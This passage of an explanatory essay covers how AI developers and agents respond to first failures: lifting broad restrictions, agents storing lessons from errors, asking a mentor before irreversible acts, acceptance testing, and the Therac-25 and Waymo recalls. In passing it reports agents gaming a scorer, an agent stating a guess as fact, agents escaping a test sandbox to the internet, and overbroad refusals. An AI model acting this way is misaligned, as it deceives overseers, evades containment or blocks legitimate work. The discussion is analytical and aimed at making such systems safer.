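Altman had also promised to allow erotica for verified adults, which would have lifted an older restriction. Adler writes that OpenAI prohibited erotic uses in 2021 because it lacked the tools to manage them safely, and decided they would "have to wait". In 2026, OpenAI shelved Altman's plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

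Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reported that one obstacle was a 12% error rate in the software that estimates users' ages. If that means the software mistakes 12% of minors for adults, it would give 120,000 out of every million minors access to adult material. OpenAI would have replaced a broad restriction with a narrower one that didn't yet work.

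### Why people overreact to single errors

Public opinion pressures developers to respond broadly, and people seem to generalize more from AI errors than from human ones. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reported 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. An experiment about fraud detection found a similar gap among people with a technology background.

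Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In another experiment, they told all participants that 35–40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, so that different assumptions about the usual error rate could not easily explain the result. The gap remained, and participants' beliefs about how similar the algorithms or people were to one another accounted for most of it.

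In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four more experiments. They suggest that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors.

Some of this generalization is reasonable, because two products that run on the same model may well share its faults, whereas two benefits officers think separately. But it is a mistake to assume that systems are alike without checking. Arkansas and Kentucky may have bought their software from different companies, in which case an error in one state's system is only weak evidence of an error in the other's. The gap is also only about half a point on the scale, so it doesn't explain every overreaction.

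Overreaction can be dangerous when people switch to something worse. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they drove to avoid flying. Critics have questioned how much of the increase came from this switch, since stress could also have made people drive less safely. It still makes sense to ask what people will do instead when an AI system is restricted. A patient who can't get an answer from a chatbot might call a doctor, or might follow advice from a stranger on a forum.

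### The case for a broad restriction, and how to end it

A broad restriction can still be the right response on the first day, when the developer does not know the cause. Any narrow rule written then is a guess, and a wrong guess may expose someone else to irreversible harm. The losses from a short restriction are usually easier to reverse.

Suppose the clinic requires staff to approve every change the agent makes. At three minutes each, 200 changes a day take ten hours to approve. That may be tolerable for a week, while the developer replays the incident and finds that blank fields are the trigger. If only 5% of changes involve a blank field, the clinic can require approval only for those, which takes half an hour a day. Keeping the original rule for a year would waste more than 2,000 hours.

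A broad filter may also be justified when the alternative is no access at all. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that users should compare Fable 5 with the older Opus model, not with an unfiltered version that Anthropic was never going to offer. Getting the older model 5% of the time is better than getting it 100% of the time. The argument is sound for most users but does little to help the biologist.

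Ending a restriction is the harder problem, because whoever lifts it may take the blame for the next incident, while nobody takes the blame for years of lost use. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated to the Times that Google and Apple might already be able to tell primates from people but feared the damage to their reputations if they got it wrong.

An expiry date helps because someone then has to justify keeping the restriction. For minor harms, the restriction can lapse unless a named person renews it and gives a reason. For severe harms, it should stay in force by default, but the developer should have to record what it has learned since the last review and what evidence would be enough to relax it. A restriction meant to last "until we fix the problem" has no expiry date and can stay in place for years, as it did in Google Photos.

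Developers can often replace a broad filter with a narrower one once they understand which harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company did this in August 2026. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define blocked and allowed content, described the harmless uses in detail and asked a range of experts for comments. It then retrained the filter and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research with dangerous applications.

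Anthropic relaxed some safeguards more slowly than others. The later Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the margin would block some harmless uses, although fewer than Fable 5 had blocked at launch.

Before switching to a narrower filter, a developer can run it alongside the broad one, without acting on its decisions, and examine the messages on which they disagree. But reviewing a random sample of these messages can give false reassurance if harmful ones are rare. Suppose the narrower filter would release 900,000 messages that the broad one blocks, including 100 harmful ones. Reviewers who read a random 3,000 of them would find no harmful messages about 72% of the time. The developer therefore also needs to test the narrower filter on requests already known to be harmful, including some that weren't used to build it.

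The developer can then relax the restriction in stages, as Google did with Gemini. It should start with the users who lose the most from the restriction and pose the least risk. For a biology filter, these might be researchers whose institutions can vouch for them. The developer should decide beforehand what would make it stop or reverse the process. At each stage, it should count wrongful refusals as well as harm, or it could complete every stage without learning whether the people it had been blocking can now do their work.

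## How an AI agent should learn from its own first failure

The clinic's developer can spend a week replaying the canceled heart scan. The agent may learn of its mistake within a minute, when the receptionist mentions that the patient had confirmed by phone, and it still has the rest of the day's appointments to manage. It should:

1. Stop canceling appointments, along with any other task that relies on the same assumption.
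2. Undo the cancellation only if that is safe. The urgent patient may already have the slot, so restoring the scan could cancel her visit.
3. Tell a person what it did, what it has checked and what it is only guessing.
4. Ask about anything it cannot safely undo, such as which of the two patients should keep the slot.
5. Write down a lesson for later tasks.

The third step would have helped in the Replit incident, where the agent stated a guess about the rollback as fact. Telling someone also matters when an agent has done nothing wrong itself. A few agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, but it went ahead without them.

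The last step is hard because a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes where an agent can store a lesson. A lesson kept only in the current conversation is lost when the session ends. The agent can also save the lesson in a file that it loads for similar tasks, or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the failure. Most of the systems below store text, which people can read and correct.

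### From a failure to a stored lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this kind of memory. After each failed attempt at a task, a language model wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong, and the next attempt began with up to three of these explanations in the prompt. The agent eventually completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks, such as chilling a tomato. But every retry repeated the same task in a fresh copy of the same house. The clinic can't undo a missed scan, and its next problem will involve a different patient.

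Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, designed a memory for tasks the agent has not seen before. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the record of a finished task and judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
2. The model extracts a few lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself.
3. The system adds them to a store.
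4. When a new task arrives, the system looks for stored items with a similar meaning and puts them in the agent's instructions.

*Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reproduces a prompt of this type for failed tasks. The prompt tells the model to work out why the attempt failed before writing at most three lessons, and to leave out names specific to that task.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this memory raised success on a set of website tasks from 40.5% to 48.8%. On the shopping tasks, learning from failures as well as successes raised the rate from 46.5% to 49.7%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The model that judged success was right only 72.7% of the time, but in simulations the results changed little as its accuracy varied from 70% to 90%. That is reassuring about average performance, but less so about rare harms, because they barely affect a success rate.

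*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) looks more closely at what an agent can learn from failures. An agent did 200 tasks for each of four simulated users, choosing from hundreds of tools. After every 20 tasks, a model reviewed the records and updated two lists, one of lessons from successes and one of lessons from failures. Each list could hold ten lessons, and each lesson included its evidence, a note on when to apply it and a confidence rating.

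| Lessons available | Needed tools found | Tool calls that were correct | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, and lessons from successes made it waste fewer calls. Either kind improved the answers, though the differences among the last three rows of the final column could be due to chance.

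Lessons also helped with very different tasks. When the researchers swapped the final lists of two users whose tasks had little in common, the share of correct answers rose to 75.0%, from 72.0% without memory. The share reached 78.5% when the agent could keep revising the swapped lists, about the same as when it built its own.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, found something similar in programming. They gave an agent lessons from five coding benchmarks and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for all six. Short general insights raised the average score from 52.3% to 56.0%. Raw logs of earlier commands raised it only to 53.4%, and on one benchmark they lowered the score from 31.5% to 27.0%. The agent mostly carried over habits, such as checking its work before submitting it, and very little code.

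### One failure, three lessons

General lessons travel further, but they can also travel too far. The clinic's agent could write any of these after canceling the scan:

| Lesson | Prescription refill with a blank allergy field | Patient cancels her own unconfirmed appointment | Blank fax number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't cancel a heart scan if the "confirmed" field is blank. | Refills it | Cancels it | Carries on |
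| Ask before acting on any record with a blank field. | Asks | Asks needlessly | Asks needlessly |
| A blank may only mean that nobody entered the information. If the missing information could make an action harmful, ask first. A patient's own request is enough to cancel her appointment. | Asks | Cancels it | Carries on |

The third lesson is the best because it includes a reason, which the agent can apply to prescriptions, and a limit, which keeps the agent from pestering the staff. But the agent has less evidence for the lesson than the wording suggests. The developer needed dozens of replays to show that blank fields caused the failure, but the agent has only one event. It should store the lesson as a conjecture, with a description of the event and a note of what would count against the lesson. In the prompt for one experiment, *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* instructs the model not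 to "turn a situational concern into a universal rule".

### The right lesson at the wrong time

A good lesson can do harm if the agent retrieves it for the wrong task. Searching by similarity makes this likely because opposite tasks can look almost identical. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of heating tin until it melts and cooling it until it solidifies. In one group of simulated science tasks, an agent with no memory succeeded, but an agent using the built-in memory of Hermes, an open-source agent framework, retrieved steps for an opposite goal, followed them exactly and scored −100.

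The STRATA system links opposite procedures (heat and cool, create and delete) so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning about the other. The warnings raised its average score on the science tasks from 78.7 to 96.7. But there were only 23 of these tasks, and the researchers had to list the opposites by hand. Two of its other rules would be easy to copy. If no stored lesson is similar enough to the task, the agent gets none, and a failed attempt can produce a warning but never a procedure to follow. *CAVE-Mem* (2026) also attaches conditions to each lesson and withholds the lesson when they aren't met.

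Lessons also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that depended on something they had learned in an earlier task. They succeeded 97–100% of the time when the earlier experience was still valid. When it was out of date, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten, so more practice with the old method made them worse. But agents with no earlier task succeeded only 3–10% of the time, so wiping the memory after every change would have been a poor solution.

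It can be better for an agent to store what to check than the answer it found. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which a control reversed direction between levels. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the next level and failed. In two of them, it then rewrote its program so that the agent had to supply the direction each time, and it adapted to the next reversal within a few moves. In the third, it replaced the old direction with the new one and failed again when the control switched back. The clinic's agent should likewise store "check whether the software records phone confirmations" rather than "the software doesn't record phone confirmations", which will become false after an upgrade.

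### How a mistaken lesson spreads

Some lessons are bad from the start. In an experiment in *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to find a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. There were none. The memory system stored the advice to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold, but not how to check whether any did. On three related tasks, where some projects did qualify, the agent retrieved this advice and answered "N/A" in all 24 attempts. A later version of the system stored instructions to open the list, sort it by stars and check the counts, and the agent got all 24 right. The researchers had changed two parts of the system between versions, so it is unclear which change produced the better lesson.

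Deleting a bad rule from an agent's memory may not get rid of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a wrong rule leads to wrong actions, the records of those actions go into memory, and the agent later derives the same rule from the records. Suppose the clinic's agent has stored the rule "blank means unconfirmed" and cancels 50 appointments before anyone complains. If someone then deletes only the rule, the records of those 50 cancellations stay in memory and still appear to support it.

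Their solution keeps the records and outcomes but not the lessons. For each new task, the agent decides whether to write new guidance from relevant records, and it discards any guidance after the task. The averages below cover three models on three benchmarks, using only tasks the agent had not practiced on.

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
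| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance when useful | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory worked better than no memory, but adding stored lessons to the records made results worse. The evidence that errors were reproduced in this way is only correlational. Temporary guidance also has a safety drawback, because nobody can review a rule that exists only during one task.

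If the agent does keep lessons, correcting a bad one is probably better than deleting it. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, selected customer-service cases in which an agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. Either removing or correcting the lesson made the original error recur less often. In tests in *StateWise* (2026), however, removing a wrong record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed.

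### The hot stove effect

An agent that acts on a wrong lesson will sometimes discover the mistake, but this is much less likely if the lesson is to avoid something. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and never sat on any stove again, even a cold one. They offered it as an explanation for why people and organizations seem averse to risk, which others had attributed to character or culture.

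Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* traces the effect to an asymmetry. A learner that overrates an option keeps using it and discovers the mistake, while a learner that underrates it stops using it, so the mistake stays. Denrell extends the theory to learners that use the option less instead of stopping.

An agent that permanently drops any tool that fails on first use will lose 10% of the tools that work 90% of the time. If it instead drops a tool after three failures in the first five uses, it will lose only 0.9% of those good tools. It will also drop 84% of the tools that work just 30% of the time, compared with 70% under the first rule. The drawback is a few more failures with each bad tool.

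If an agent has learned to avoid a tool, reviewing its list of lessons won't help unless someone also tries the tool again. The memory prompt in *DAEDALUS* (2026) tells a model to drop any lesson that the latest attempt proved wrong. That rule is sensible, but an agent that avoids a tool makes no attempts that could prove the lesson wrong. Each lesson to avoid a tool therefore needs a date on which the agent or a tester tries the tool again on a harmless task.

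### When trying again is unacceptable

A few extra failures are fine if the tool is a search engine that sometimes returns an error, but not if each failure destroys a customer's only copy of something. And if one of two unfamiliar actions is ruinous, an agent that can learn only by trying can't tell which one it is before acting.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Let μₜ(x, y) be the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at step t. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these numbers, so tiny risks accumulate: at 0.01% per step, the chance of a catastrophe within 10,000 steps is 63%. The agent's *regret* is how much less likely it is than the mentor to get through safely:

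R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations, and for this the paper assumes *local generalization*. If π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, then for some constant L,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

An action the mentor would take in situation x′ is almost as safe in a similar situation x, and the possible loss grows with the distance between the two.

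This assumption isn't enough by itself. The first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows, meaning the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The main result is positive, but it also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. (Formally, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated in one place.) There is then an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking the mentor both approach zero. It keeps a set of candidate policies, favors those that have matched the mentor's answers, and usually follows one of them. It occasionally asks at random, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the mentor has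 never recommended the proposed action in a nearby situation, which limits how bad any one mistake can be.

The rate of asking can take a long time to approach zero. If n numbers describe each situation, the theorem's upper bound on that rate shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million steps is 10% when n is 1 and 72% when n is 10. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might ask far less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a clinic's staff will soon stop getting questions.

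This result covers only safety, and an agent could avoid catastrophe without getting much done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also perform well when their actions have permanent effects. The agent's average performance still approaches the mentor's, while it asks for help less often over time.

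Both results compare the agent with its mentor, so a receptionist who approves everything without reading it would be a poor mentor. How the agent judges the distance between cases matters just as much. Two patient records that differ in a single blank field look nearly identical as text, like the instructions for heating and cooling tin, and an agent that treats them as similar won't ask when it should. So it is safer for the developer to list the actions that always require a question, such as deleting data or canceling treatment, than to leave the decision to ask entirely to the agent.

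### Who approves a lesson, and who receives it

Agents are poor judges of their own lessons. *Beyond Self-Reflection* gives the example of a customer who wants to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. The system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it did things in the wrong order and should try again. On a set of retail tasks that included failures, 22% of the lessons an agent wrote about its own work endorsed a mistake like this.

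The researchers reduced this to 5% by dividing the work among three models. Two different models each attempted a task twice, a third compared the four attempts and proposed lessons, and the first two then voted on each lesson. In a separate test of the voting, 80 of every 100 proposed lessons were correct. Requiring both votes kept about 66 of the correct lessons and two of the 20 wrong ones, while a single reviewer kept 70 to 72 correct and six to eight wrong. For lessons about irreversible actions, it is worth losing a few more correct ones to keep out more of the wrong ones.

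Models can share blind spots, so a person should also review the most important lessons. This is practical only if the list is short. An agent that handles 200 tasks a day and writes three lessons from each would produce 600 lessons a day, which nobody will read. A person could check a list of 20 every week. *Teach and Grow* (2026), a paper on robots, points out that an operator can correct an overgeneralized rule in a written memory, which is difficult when the experience exists only in a model's weights.

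An agent should need a person's approval before it adopts a lesson that makes it less cautious. If the clinic's agent decides that routine visits don't need confirmation, a person should approve that rule before it takes effect. If it decides to ask about blank fields more often, the new rule can take effect at once and expire in a week unless someone renews it. The developer should also turn the most important lessons into checks in the software, because in the Harness-R1 experiments checks on actions helped more than extra advice.

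Sharing lessons between agents can multiply both the benefit and the damage. Suppose 20 agents each try a tool that works 90% of the time, and any agent's first failure removes it for everyone. There is an 88% chance that all 20 will lose a good tool. A lesson about an unreliable tool should therefore apply only to the agent that learned it until several agents have reported the same problem. A warning about irreversible harm should spread after one event, as a temporary instruction to ask first, because another patient could lose a scan before the warning spreads if agents wait for a second event. Facts about one clinic's software should go only to agents that use the same software, and patients' details should not be shared at all.

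Some bad lessons will get through anyway. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) notes that faulty records can enter an agent's memory even when people inspect its work. Each shared lesson should therefore be labeled with the event it came from and the later lessons that drew on it, so that the developer can withdraw them all together. Agents shouldn't pass lessons directly to one another, because nobody can then review or recall them. The agents on OpenAI's package server did this, and some of the lessons they passed on were about how to fool the scorer.

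## Deciding when a repaired system can return to service

In July 2026 OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after closing only the hole that agents had used to reach the internet, and the agents soon got online again. The clinic's developer can do better by writing an *acceptance test*, a set of cases with pass marks that the repaired agent must meet before staff stop checking its work.

| Cases | Example from the clinic | Pass mark |
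|---|---|---|
| The original failure | The heart scan with the blank field | No wrong cancellation in 300 runs |
| Held-out variants | Prescription refills with a blank allergy field | No unapproved refill in 300 runs |
| Harmless controls | A patient canceling her own appointment | No more needless questions than the clinic agreed to accept |
| Earlier incidents | Every failure the developer had repaired before this one | None returns |

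The last row is easy to forget. Some old security patches that Stone reviewed had stopped working after later software changes, and a new repair to an agent can likewise undo an earlier one.

The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and someone who didn't write the repair should judge the results. A person who has spent three weeks on a repair may dismiss one failure in 300 runs as a glitch in the test. An AI judge needs the same independence, so it shouldn't run on the same model as the agent.

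### A repair agent that cannot change its own test

Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, describe a working protocol of this kind. Their agents run experiments on recommendation models, which choose what people see in an app. When the same error keeps appearing across experiments, a repair agent can propose a change to the shared tools or instructions:

1. Software groups the failures by *signature*, such as the error message or the checker's finding, so that a recurring fault keeps the same label.
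2. The repair agent reads some examples and writes a limited change in an isolated workspace. It cannot alter the evidence, the acceptance rules or the choice of test cases.
3. The system tests the change on the target failures and on controls that worked before.
4. A person approves the change.
5. If the same signature returns after deployment, the investigation can reopen.

The third step depends on what the agent changed. To test a new error classifier, the system can run archived failures through the old and new versions. Testing new instructions requires fresh outputs, because rechecking an old plan cannot show whether the instructions produce better plans. For these tests, the protocol reserves some target and control cases for acceptance and reruns the old version several times to measure how much its results vary by chance.

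An earlier revision shows why the held-out cases matter. After the agent rewrote its planning instructions, the share of first drafts with all the required parts rose from 37.5% to 95%. But the test reused the 40 inputs whose failures had prompted the revision, so the result is a successful replay and little evidence of how the agent would perform on new inputs.

Checking only for the original error's signature can also miss a repeat of the harm. If the clinic's agent next cancels a patient's scan because it misreads a date, the error will have a different signature. It is safer to reopen the investigation when either the signature or the harm returns.

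### How many clean runs are enough

If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Read the other way, zero failures in n runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

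| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Failures per million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This is different from the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what one believed beforehand.

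The test can also reject a good system. An agent that fails once in a million runs has a failure rate ten times lower than the strictest bound in the table, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs. The developer therefore needs a plan for what to do after a failed test.

A bigger problem is that the test cases may not resemble real use. Suppose blank fields cause all of the agent's failures, and appear in 5% of real tasks but only 1% of test tasks. Then 300,000 clean runs include just 3,000 with a blank field. Those 3,000 runs show only that the agent fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks with a blank field, so its failure rate in real use could be 5 in 100,000, five times what the developer thinks. Repeating a few hundred scenarios a thousand times each causes a similar problem, because the runs are not independent samples of what customers do.

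By the same reasoning, if blank fields are the only cause, 15,000 clean runs on tasks with blank fields are enough for an overall bound of 1 in 100,000. That is a twentieth of the testing otherwise needed, but the saving depends on the diagnosis being right.

### Testing again after a failure

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) worked on this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 *demands* (situations that call for a shutdown). A simulator generated realistic demands by choosing a type of accident and then details such as the size and location of a pipe break.

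They start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally plausible. After r failures in n demands, the density for the failure probability p is proportional to

pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

A test of 4,602 demands is enough if the software doesn't fail on any of them. If it fails on one, the developer has to find and remove the fault, and the obvious next step is to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the test. People defended this as cautious because it gives no credit for the successful demands before the failure.

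Littlewood and Wright show that letting repaired software retake the same test is not always cautious, because it ignores the earlier failure. Software that can retake the test indefinitely will eventually pass, whatever its quality. For example, software that fails on exactly one demand in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of passing each time. With automated tests, a developer could easily make 100 attempts, and would then have a 63% chance of passing at least once.

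They calculate how long the next test should be under two rules. The first keeps the original target. The second requires 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will produce no failures. Both rules require an initial test of 4,602 demands without a failure.

| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands, original target | Further clean demands, prediction target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
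| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the first rule, a late failure makes the next test shorter. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second, under which a failed test always leads to a longer one. It also answers a more useful question, since the people near a reactor care whether the software will work next year. The version for continuous operation shows where the extra length comes from. After j failures in a total time T, the chance of no failures in the next t₀ is

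(T / (T + t₀))ʲ⁺¹

To keep this chance at 99%, T has to roughly double after one failure and triple after two.

### When evidence from before the repair still counts

Both rules assume that the repair left the failure rate unchanged. This assumption is cautious if the repair worked, but Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could make the software much worse, which their method doesn't account for.

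Later work uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer while remaining consistent with that belief. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this to a driverless car moving to a new setting. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting has slightly fewer adverse scenarios.

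That result applies to a change of surroundings. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter about changes to the software. It says the evidence should come from the same version, and that results from earlier versions of a machine-learning component are probably unusable because nobody can explain what the model learned.

I expect the value of earlier runs to depend on the repair. If the clinic's developer adds an approval step before cancellations and leaves the model alone, earlier clean runs in which the agent canceled nothing are still good evidence. If the developer retrains the model, any of its behavior may have changed, and the old runs are mainly useful as a list of cases to run again.

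### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) is the standard account.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the failure. It suspected a switch that indicated the position of a turntable, redesigned that part of the machine, and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

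Testing could hardly have supported this claim. If the old machine had failed once in 10,000 treatments, the new one would have to fail less than once in a billion, and showing that would take about three billion treatments without a failure. The figure could only have come from an analysis, which assumed that AECL had found the cause.

In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose because of a software fault that appeared when an operator edited the treatment settings quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce this failure either. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7, and the same fault caused another overdose four days later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to trigger it by practicing the edits at speed. In January 1987 a different software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter periodically returned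 to zero, which made the machine skip a safety check.

If nobody can reproduce the original failure, the acceptance test lacks its first case, and clean runs are very weak evidence that the repair worked. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, could have run for months with a slow typist without showing its fault, because the fault appeared only when the operator edited the treatment settings quickly.

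### Waymo and stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo driverless taxi stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17 based on a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA inferred in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

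Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

Waymo traced the problem to an interaction between two pieces of software. Its cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software then sometimes decided that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and made the car proceed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on December 10, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already installed the fix on all of them between November 5 and November 17. The company knew of no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault.

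The 12 citations suggest that the fix was too narrow from the start. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations either had another cause or never led to a citation that Waymo counted.

| Period | Violations in Austin | Software on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 5, 2025 | 14 | Old |
| November 5 to November 14 | 5 | Old on some cars, new on others |
| November 17 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | New on all of them |

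Waymo assured Austin ISD on November 5 that updates were in place, but five violations followed. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In a November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the school district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

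Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix because the rollout was still under way, but they are better evidence that Waymo gave its assurance too early. Waymo refused to suspend service and said its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The later violations are more informative. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reported that on December 1 a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the Austin total at 24 by mid-January. Excluding three weeks for holidays, violations fell from about 1.5 a week to about one. If the fix had done nothing, a drop that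 large would still occur by chance roughly a fifth of the time.

One of these later cases had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.

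Waymo's fix addressed one reason its cars passed stopped buses, but a car that passes for any other reason still endangers a child at the bus stop. To catch the second failure before it happened, Waymo would have had to test the whole service, including its remote assistants and the pictures and questions they receive. In December, NHTSA had asked about this in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including when a remote assistant may tell a car to proceed.

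Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing a fix meant to stop its vehicles from illegally passing school buses. On November 6, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) added another violation, on March 25, to its own inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

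Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but the fix may still have helped. The old software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the rest of that school year lasted about 24 weeks. If the fix had halved the weekly rate, most incidents would still have come after it. To judge the fix, we need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after it. NHTSA requested that number in December 2025, but even its total count of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

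Waymo also told reporters that it had received no citations since March. If that is right, it went roughly 19 school weeks without one, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.16 citations a week. Austin alone had been recording 1.5 violations a week. Citations are not the same as violations, and the claim is Waymo's own, but the comparison suggests that the improvements Waymo made after the recall worked much better than the original fix.

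### Waymo's other recalls and its crash record

Waymo was more cautious with two other faults in 2026. Its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. By April 20, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated the maps on every affected car while still developing a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's recall notice. The cars could also enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving before it had a repair for this fault, according to NHTSA.

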